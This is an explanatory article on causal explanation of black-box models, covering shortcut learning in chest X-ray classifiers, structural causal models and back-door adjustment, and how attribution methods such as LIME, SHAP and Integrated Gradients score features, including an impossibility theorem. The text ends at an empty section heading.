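# Causal explanation of black-box models and the problem of spurious correlations

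## What makes an explanation of a model causal

A black-box model is a predictor whose outputs can be observed but whose reasoning cannot be read directly. Deep neural networks are the usual example. The pneumonia network described below has 6,963,081 adjustable parameters, and a radiologist would learn nothing from reading them. People who use or audit such a model therefore turn to post hoc explanations, which are accounts of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. These are usually feature attributions, which score each input feature (a pixel, a word, a blood pressure reading) for its part in a prediction. On an image, the scores form a heat map.

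It is hard to tell whether the features in an attribution are causes, as they appear to be, and what they cause, largely because of spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is an association that helps prediction in the training data but does not reflect the mechanism the task is about. A spuriously correlated feature that a model has learned to rely on is called a shortcut.

### A hospital tag on a chest X-ray

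In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest radiographs from American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the radiographs were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test radiographs from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps showed that it had learned to detect the small metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. These tokens often differ between hospitals.

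A model can score well at detecting pneumonia across hospitals just by identifying which hospital each film came from. When the team ranked films only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, they got an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random film with the disease above a random film without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Their network, trained on films from both hospitals, reached 0.931 on a mixed test set but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films when each was tested alone. Much of its performance on the mixed set probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

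To check this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With a 5% rate at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new films from the same hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third system in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the hospital was a better predictor of the disease and the network relied on it more, scoring 0.899 on new films from the same two hospitals but 0.641 on those from Indiana.

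If a heat map for such a classifier highlights the token, a user might want to know whether the token changes the model's output, whether it changes the disease, and which of the two the heat map is about.

The pneumonia study is strong but indirect evidence that the token affects the model's output, since nobody altered a token and measured the change in the pneumonia score. The token is also far from the only clue to the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested the effect directly on a different set of models by swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. The marker more common among positive films raised the predicted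 odds of COVID-19, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, which shows that the markers affected those models' output.

The token has no causal effect on the disease. The patient either has pneumonia or doesn't before a technician places the token, and using a different token wouldn't change that.

A heat map usually doesn't indicate whether it describes the model or the patient. This hardly matters when the highlighted feature is a metal token, because no doctor believes that tokens cause pneumonia, but it matters a good deal when the feature is medically plausible. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes a system that flags a patient for sepsis and an explanation that puts low blood pressure at the top. A clinician will naturally take this to mean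 that sepsis has made the patient's blood pressure drop, but the explanation only shows which feature the model used.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

Causal modelling supplies a vocabulary for keeping these questions apart. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and some noise:

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}(V_i), U_i)$$

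Here $\mathrm{pa}(V_i)$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $V_i$, and $U_i$ for whatever the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with the noise set aside:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

In each equation, the variables on the right-hand side cause the variable on the left, not the other way around. A causal graph shows these directions without the arithmetic. Each variable has an arrow coming from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, so the grill's graph includes Gas level → Flame → Meat cooked.

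An intervention, written $do(X = x)$ in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's equation with $X = x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the meat cooks according to the new flame, but the gas knob stays where it was. In the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow into the flame.

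A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other. In the encyclopedia's example, Cheryl's occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. Using the entry's numbers, the chance that she has a migraine is about 0.65 if someone sees her eat a banana, but 0.26, her average rate, if someone makes her eat one.

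A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between them that wasn't there. For example, the flame on a gas grill is a collider of the gas and the igniter. The two may be unrelated in general, but if the flame is out and somebody has pressed the igniter, the gas must be off. A data set of only hospital inpatients also holds a collider, admission, fixed, so two conditions that each lead to admission can correlate among the patients.

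A counterfactual is what the outcome would have been in this same case had some variable been different. For example, the meat came out well done, but with a low flame it would have been rare. Computing a counterfactual means using what actually happened to update the noise terms, replacing the equation for the variable in question, and solving the equations again. The first step makes counterfactuals more demanding than interventions. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, 11% of people exposed to asbestos get lung cancer, as do 6% of unexposed people. Ted was exposed and got cancer. If 6 of every 11 such patients would have fallen ill anyway, the probability that he would have escaped cancer without the asbestos is 5/11, or about 0.45. If none of them would have, because the 6% among the unexposed are different people whom asbestos would have protected, the probability is 1. Even if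 we know exactly how asbestos changes the cancer rate, the probability for Ted could be anywhere from 5/11 to 1.

*Causal Inference* (2025) reviews structural models alongside two alternative formalisms, potential outcomes and causal graphs. Structural models suit the explanation of black-box models because a trained model is itself a set of equations that produce an output from inputs.

### Observing a tag and setting a tag

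The tag example needs only three variables. Let $X$ be 1 if a film carries a Mount Sinai-style token, let $Z$ be the hospital, and let $Y$ be 1 if the film shows pneumonia. The graph is

$$X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

The causal graph has no arrow from $X$ to $Y$. The hospital determines which token the technician uses. It is also correlated with the pneumonia rate, partly because most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia more liberally.

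Zech and colleagues report 14,515 pneumonia films out of 42,396 at Mount Sinai and 1,353 out of 112,120 at NIH. Suppose 90% of the Mount Sinai films and 10% of the NIH films carry the tag. Then about 49,400 films have it, and about 13,200 of those show pneumonia, so $E[Y \mid X = 1]$ is 26.7%. Among the films without the tag, the rate is 2.5%. Anyone looking only at tags and diagnoses would see a tenfold difference in risk.

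Now put the tag on every film by intervention. Nobody's lungs change, so the pneumonia rate stays at the overall figure of 15,868 in 154,516, or 10.3%. Remove the tag from every film, and it is still 10.3%. Two formulas show where the difference comes from:

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, P(Z = z \mid X = x)$$

$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\, P(Z = z)$$

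The observed rate and the rate under intervention differ only in how they weight the hospitals. Mount Sinai supplies 77.3% of the tagged films, so the observed rate is 0.773 × 34.24% + 0.227 × 1.21% = 26.7%. Mount Sinai supplies 27.4% of all films, so the rate under intervention is 0.274 × 34.24% + 0.726 × 1.21% = 10.3%.

The second formula, the back-door adjustment, lets an analyst compute the result of an intervention that nobody has performed. *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) uses it to train a radiograph classifier and derives it from three facts about cutting the arrow into $X$. The cut does not change the distribution of $Z$ or the way $Y$ responds to $X$ and $Z$ together. It also makes $X$ and $Z$ independent, so $P(Z = z)$ can replace $P(Z = z \mid X = x)$.

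The formula holds for a set of variables $Z$ that meets the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

1. No member of $Z$ is an effect of $X$, direct or indirect.
2. $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow pointing into $X$. A path is blocked if $Z$ contains a variable on it that is not a collider on that path, or if the path runs through a collider and $Z$ contains neither the collider nor any of its effects.

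Adjusting for more variables is not always safer, because some of them may be colliders. Adjusting for a collider, which is a common effect of two other variables, can open a path between them that was closed before.

The formula needs data for every combination of tag and hospital. If all Mount Sinai films carried the tag and no NIH films did, there would be no untagged Mount Sinai films from which to estimate $E[Y \mid X = 0, Z = \text{Mount Sinai}]$, and we could not separate the effect of the tag from that of the hospital. Real data sets come close to this. DeGrave and colleagues point out that many COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive films from one source and negative films from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

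The other limit is that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion, as *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes. An analyst has to base the causal graph on experiments or on knowledge of how radiology departments work.

### Why the shadow does not explain the flagpole

Philosophers of science arrived at interventions from another direction, by asking what an explanation is. For much of the twentieth century, the leading answer was Carl Hempel's, that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and the particular circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes the best-known counterexample, in which a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow with the sun at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon. The laws of light give the shadow's length as $s = h / \tan\theta$, which seems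 to explain that length. But the same laws allow an equally valid derivation of the pole's height from the shadow and the sun's angle, $h = s \tan\theta$, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height.

Correlation is symmetric, so it also cannot show whether the pole's height explains the shadow's length or the reverse. An intervention can show this. With the sun at 45 degrees, sawing the ten-metre pole in half shortens its shadow from ten metres to five. Shortening the shadow by shining a floodlight on its far half does not change the pole's height.

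The philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation on this asymmetry. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), $C$ causes $E$ if and only if some possible intervention on $C$ would change $E$ or its probability distribution. An explanation of why $E$ has its actual value requires a true causal generalization linking $C$ to $E$, the actual value of $C$, and a way to work out how $E$ would have differed had $C$ been different. Woodward calls the questions such an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

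The last requirement also rules out irrelevant factors. Men who take birth control pills never get pregnant, but the pills do not explain this, because the men would not get pregnant without them either.

Woodward's generalizations don't have to be universal laws. Hooke's law fails once a spring breaks, but it explains the spring's force over the range of stretching where it holds. Claims about a model can sensibly be limited in the same way. For example, "This token raises the score" might hold for adult chest films of the kind the model was trained on and fail for children's.

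Critics object that Woodward still needs to explain what makes an intervention "possible", and what makes claims about interventions true when nobody carries them out. These worries are serious for causes such as a person's sex or a country's history, but much less so for a computer program, because anyone with access can change an input and run the program again. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, adopt Woodward's account to explain such programs. They hold that explaining a black box means building a causal model of its behaviour. Measures of association are not enough, because they are symmetric and can include features that make no difference to the output.

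*Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022) uses the flagpole example again to discuss machine-learning procedures that infer the direction of causation from observational data. These procedures rely heavily on assumptions about independence and invariance.

### The model and the world

Suppose somebody trains a model to estimate the heights of flagpoles from the lengths of their shadows. Lengthen the shadow in the input and the estimate goes up. By Woodward's test, the shadow explains the estimate. It still does not explain the pole. The full chain runs

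$$\text{pole} \rightarrow \text{shadow} \rightarrow \text{estimate}$$

and someone who asks "what does the shadow explain?" has to choose between its two ends.

Every explanation of a predictive model involves this choice. It could explain the model itself, whose output is $\hat{Y} = f(X)$, where $X$ is now the whole input. This is already a structural equation, so the inputs cause the output by construction. An investigator can set the inputs to any values, independently of the hospital, the technician and everything else that normally determines them, so there is no confounder to adjust for. The practical difficulties include choosing which inputs to change, what to change them to, and whether to change them one at a time or together. Sani and colleagues give the example of a photograph's background. Changing one background pixel does nothing, but placing the subject against a different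 background may change the prediction completely.

This guarantee covers the raw inputs. Most users want an explanation in terms of concepts, meaning features that people can name, such as "effusion in the lung", and confounding is again a problem at that level. In one of the graphs that Sani and colleagues draw, a disease produces several findings, the findings appear as pixels, and the model uses some of the pixels. One finding has a causal path to the prediction, while another has none but still correlates with it, because the disease affects both that finding and the prediction. An analyst with a table of findings and predictions would see that both findings correlate with the prediction and could easily conclude that both cause it.

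An explanation could also be about the world that the data came from. For that, the model's equation is not enough, however accurate the model. Suppose a classifier's only input is the tag from the worked example, and it predicts pneumonia as well as the tag allows. It outputs 26.7% for films with the tag and 2.5% for films without. Adding the tag to a film therefore raises the output by 24 percentage points, and an explanation that reports this effect on the output is correct. But the tag has no effect on pneumonia. A good predictor learns $E[Y \mid X = x]$, so any spurious correlation in the data becomes a real effect on the predictor's output.

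The same plot can sometimes describe either a model or the real world. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as an analyst varies one feature and leaves the others as they are in the data. Reading it as a description of the model requires no causal graph. According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), it can also be read as the feature's effect on the real outcome, provided that the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. The plot does not show whether they do. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) represents both the model and the world in one diagram by adding the black box's prediction as a variable to a structural causal model of the world. An intervention on a feature can then affect the prediction through the feature's real-world effects. This method requires somebody to supply the causal model of the world.

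The user's question can help identify which causal model an explanation should describe. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) sorts questions this way. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world's causal model, while a question about a network's internal architecture or feature weights is about the network's own causal model. Karimi also argues that complete explanations always require the true causal model, which is a much stronger claim than is needed here.

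### Three ways for an explanation to fail

With the two targets apart, it is possible to name what can go wrong.

Missed reliance occurs when a model uses a shortcut that the explanation does not show. For example, a heat map may highlight the lungs and reassure the radiologist, even though swapping the token would have changed the diagnosis. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting a tag in the training data, so that they know what the explanation should show.

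False attribution is the reverse error, in which the explanation credits a feature that the model does not use. Any method that scores association will tend to credit the finding that has no path to the prediction in the graph from Sani and colleagues. A hospital might then waste months removing from its films an artefact that never affected the model.

Both are errors about the model, and experiments on the model can expose them. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps had highlighted the markers and the shoulder region, so they edited the images to test whether the models relied on either. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 too, which suggests that the models were using how patients were positioned.

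Causal misreading is different because the explanation may be accurate. It happens when someone mistakes a true account of what the model uses for an account of what causes the outcome in the world. CHAI describes a brain-tumour classifier that gave the right answer based on the patient's eyeball. The eyeball caused the classification but not the tumour. According to the post, clinicians can handle this distinction once someone points it out. That may be right for eyeballs, but blood pressure in sepsis is a harder test because the mistaken reading makes medical sense.

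More experiments on a model will not correct a reader who mistakes an effect of a disease for its cause. Zech and colleagues discuss chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which often appear in X-rays with that diagnosis. A classifier could learn to look for the tube. Erasing the tube from the image would then lower the predicted risk, as the heat map suggested, and seem to confirm the mistaken belief that tubes endanger lungs. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the mistake either, since doctors there use chest tubes for the same reason. Correcting it takes knowledge from outside the model, in this case that the collapse comes before the tube.

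## How common methods score features, and what the scores leave out

Several algorithms can produce a heat map over a chest film, but they do not all compute the same quantity. One may give the metal token a high score and another a score near zero, even if both are implemented correctly. The meaning of a score depends on what the algorithm changed in the input and what it compared the result with.

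### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs nothing from a model except its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from a single input and divide it into parts that a person can recognise. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then takes four steps:

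1. It makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed. Removed words vanish, and removed superpixels turn grey.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It weights each copy $z$ by its closeness to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the parts present, using at most $K$ parts.

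The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the black box and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy kept. The weights $w$ are the explanation. If the patch with the token gets a weight of 0.3, the linear model predicts that the pneumonia score would be 0.3 lower with that patch greyed out. So the "what if" is about removing a patch, averaged over copies that have lost other patches too.

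LIME can expose a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and the classifier labeled 94% of held-out messages correctly. For one message, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

The same paper describes two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the sepia is in all of them. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful. Users can still measure how well the linear fit matches the model on the sampled copies, and the paper suggests reporting that figure with the explanation.

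### Following the slope

Gradient saliency needs the model's derivatives as well as its outputs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to map the parts of an image that bear on a given class. For one network and one image, the algorithm computes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, and the map shows how large each derivative is. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

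Scoring a feature by the effect of a tiny change can be misleading. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though this feature is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a failure because they hold that if an input and a reference input differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero score.

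Still, the gradient correctly shows that a small change to the feature at $x = 2$ does not affect the output. Why the output is not 0 is a different question, and answering it requires a reference point.

### Dividing up the distance from a baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$. For images the baseline is usually all black. The score of feature $i$ is

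$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, the software brightens the image from black to the actual picture in 20 to 300 steps and takes the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients for each pixel and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel's value. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the feature's value changes by 2, so its score is 1.

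The output is one number per pixel, and under mild smoothness conditions the numbers add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The method brightens all the pixels together, never one alone, and each number is the share of the total change that built up through that pixel.

Shapley values divide the same kind of difference in another way. They come from cooperative game theory, where they split a team's payoff among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them, with the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. For $d$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

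$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have substitute values. (How to choose the substitutes is a separate problem.) The fraction comes from counting the orders in which the features can be switched to their actual values one at a time. In each order, switching $j$ changes the output by some amount, and the Shapley value is the average of that change over all $d!$ orders.

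In the gas grill example, the flame is gas × igniter, with both on now and both off in the baseline. If the gas is turned on first, there is no flame until the igniter is turned on, so the igniter gets all the credit. In the other order, the gas gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. Integrated Gradients also gives each ½.

The two methods give different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full score of 1 and $x_2$ nothing, because $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight path. The Shapley values are still ½ each. Lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 2 would not change the output, which favours Integrated Gradients, but lowering it to 0 would reduce the output to 0, which favours Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them "somewhat subjective".

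Shapley-value explanations and Integrated Gradients are both justified by axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the axioms behind the Shapley value. Players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares. The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the full payoff that satisfies all of these. For Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of axioms that each single out the method. These results show that a score is the only one with certain properties, but a user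 still has to ask whether those properties are relevant to the decision at hand.

### Scoring a concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), scores concepts instead of pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that recognises doctors, where a user wants to know whether the concept "woman" matters.

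The user supplies photographs of women and a set of other photographs, and nobody needs to have thought of the concept when training the network. The algorithm runs both sets through the network as far as a chosen layer and records the activations, meaning the numbers which that layer passes on. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the dividing boundary, pointing towards the women, is the concept activation vector $v$. For each photograph of a doctor, the algorithm computes

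$$\nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

where $a$ is the photograph's activation at that layer and $h$ is the rest of the network, from there to the "doctor" score. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which this is positive.

A score of 0.8 means that a small push in the direction $v$ would raise the "doctor" output for 80% of the photographs, but it does not measure how far the output would rise. The push also happens inside the network, and there may be no real photograph that would produce the resulting activations. If most of the women in the examples are indoors and most of the other pictures show landscapes, $v$ may largely represent "indoors", which is confounding at the level of concepts.

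### Real interventions, with limits

By the standard of the previous section, computing a LIME score, a SHAP score in its common version, or a gradient is an experiment on the model. LIME greys out a patch and runs the model again, regardless of what normally determines the patch's contents. The common version of SHAP overwrites features and runs the model again, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as a hard intervention. A gradient is the limit of ever smaller interventions. The survey also says that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is right for causal claims about the world but too harsh for claims about the model.

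These experiments are often the wrong ones, partly because they change individual pixels. Users want to know how the token or the patient's posture affects the prediction, not what happens when a single pixel gets brighter. Adding up pixel scores does not answer that question when the pixels interact.

The baseline can also hide features the model relies on. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. With a black baseline, this difference is 0 for every black pixel, so those pixels score 0 however heavily the model relies on them. This is a drawback for explaining lung radiographs, where air looks dark.

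LIME's linear surrogate causes a further problem. Suppose either of two marks on a film is enough to raise the model's output from 0 to 1, and both are present. If all four combinations of marks count equally, the best linear fit gives each mark a weight of 0.5. A reader would expect erasing one mark to lower the output by 0.5, but it leaves the output at 1. Such redundancy is common. In Zech and colleagues' study, for example, each of many regions of a film was enough to identify the hospital.

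These methods involve so many choices that they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that an explanation summarizes a function, much as a mean summarizes a data set, and that papers should state which specific question each explanation answers.

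None of the five methods accounts for how the features are related in the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* focuses on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose one region of a film shows disease plus exposure, $x_1 = s + b$, and an empty corner shows only exposure, $x_2 = b$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the disease signal $s$ exactly. If exposure is unrelated to disease, the corner alone gives no information about disease, but LIME, SHAP, gradients and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to the corner.

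*Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a defect of the methods, but the fault seems to lie more in how people interpret the scores. The model does use the corner, and changing the corner changes the output, so this is not false attribution. The mistake is concluding that the corner is a sign of disease, which is causal misreading. Some newer methods, such as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), take a causal graph of the features as an extra input.

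### When an attribution is no better than a guess

The problem so far is that a score may not measure what the user wants to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about one of the most natural questions, whether the output would change if a feature changed moderately. The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties. In what follows, $\phi_j(f, \mu, x)$ denotes the score of feature $j$, where $\mu$ is the baseline, either a single reference input or a distribution of them.

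A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

In the paper's sense, a method is linear if, for any model of the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, each feature $j$ gets the same score as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. SHAP in its common form and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

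Together these leave no freedom for a model with one feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution has to be $f(1) - f(0)$. The shape of the function near the input plays no part:

| Model | Attribution, $f(1) - f(0)$ | Slope at the input | Change in output when $t$ goes from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(t) = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $f(t) = t(1-t)$ | 0 | −1 | −0.11 |
| $f(t) = \min(2t, 1)$ | +1 | 0 | 0 |
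| $f(t) = 3t - 2t^2$ | +1 | −1 | −0.12 |

A feature can get an attribution of 0 whether the model ignores it or responds to it. An attribution of +1 also doesn't show whether the output responds to small changes in the feature, because $\min(2t,1)$ is flat around the input. In the last row, the attribution is positive, but raising the feature lowers the output. If the output were the chance of getting a loan, an applicant who raised the feature because its score was positive would reduce that chance.

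The theorem extends this to models with many features under two assumptions. The first is that the baseline puts some weight outside a band around the feature's current value, where the band covers the changes of interest. A black image or a varied training set normally satisfies this. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions with any given behaviour inside the band and straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

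The proof relies on the model's values being unconstrained outside the band. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the band runs from 0.9 to 1.1. A model that ignores the feature near the input can have an attribution of 5 if $f$ is 0 throughout the band and falls in a straight line to −5 at the baseline. A model that responds to the feature near the input can have $f(t) = t - 1$ in the band and also fall in a straight line to −5 at the baseline. Both attributions are $0 - (-5) = 5$. The same construction works for any attribution value and any pair of local behaviours.

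Now imagine a user who looks at the attribution and declares either "the model ignores this feature" or "the model responds to it". The test's specificity is the chance that it correctly clears a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly flags one that responds. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in question. Since two opposite models can produce identical scores, the user must treat them alike, and

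$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flagging features by coin flip achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Flagging every feature achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better trade-off than these.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to credit a feature even where the function has flattened out. For someone asking about local changes, that credit is an error. The plain gradient does better on this task, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it gives the right answer for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model.

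### From the worst case to trained networks

Because a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues looked at averages, starting with the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a suitable baseline averaging 0, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these models, even though the functions are too simple for the main theorem to apply.

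The team also trained networks on eight data sets. Five were tables covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and objects (CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and sampled 20 test examples. To measure a feature's actual effect on the output, they made 20 copies of an example, varying only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them.

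In the first task, the user had to tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher output. In the second, the user had to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. The team tried 40 cut-offs for each attribution method and plotted true positives against false positives.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The choice of baseline affected the results for Integrated Gradients, but a user could not have known from the data in advance which one to pick. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was near chance on the images.

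The results for tables are more informative than those for images, where the team tested individual pixels. This matches how people compute heat maps, but the effect of a single pixel is tiny and no user cares about it. The second task also does not test for shortcuts, because its features were ordinary ones of varying importance and nobody had planted a misleading cue. The experiments do show that the theorem's bad cases arise under ordinary training, which produces networks for which the two leading methods reveal little about local behaviour.

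### Running the model again

If the question is how the output responds to a feature, one can change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for this. Assume that the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the features, and that the user wants to detect any response of at least $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. Draw $n$ random settings of the $p$ features in that range, run the model on each, and flag the features if the output moves. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

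$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

For one feature with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the inner fraction is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. In the paper's example, a watermark covers ten pixels, so the fraction is $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001, and a sensitivity of 90% takes just under 22,000 queries (rounded to 20,000 in the paper). With twenty pixels, the same sensitivity would take about 209 million queries.

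Even these counts are a best case, because the formula applies only when the responsive region lies well inside the range. If the region is in a corner, the fraction for each pixel falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the ten-pixel watermark takes more than 22 million queries. A network's $L$ is also rarely known.

The heavy computation comes from searching blindly. A user who already suspects the watermark can run the model just twice per image, with and without it, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers on their radiographs. Brute force is needed only when nobody has a guess about what to change, which unfortunately is when people use heat maps.

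### What the theorem leaves alone

This theorem rules out a certain use of the scores, but other writers have misreported it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

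The result from Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to linear models. If $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$, the attribution of feature $j$ is $w_j$ times the feature's distance from the baseline, so dividing by that distance recovers $w_j$ exactly. The result does not cover gradients, LIME or TCAV, because they are not both complete and linear. It also excludes the version of SHAP that fills in absent features according to their correlation with the others, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

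The theorem also does not apply to features that are simply present or absent, because its proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. This exception matters for shortcuts. If a token is either on the film or not, the baseline is "not", and the token's effect does not depend on anything else, then its attribution is $f(\text{present}) - f(\text{absent})$, which is exactly the effect of adding it. The theorem is therefore an argument against inferring the token's effect from the scores of its pixels, not against scoring the token as a single unit.

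### Work since the theorem

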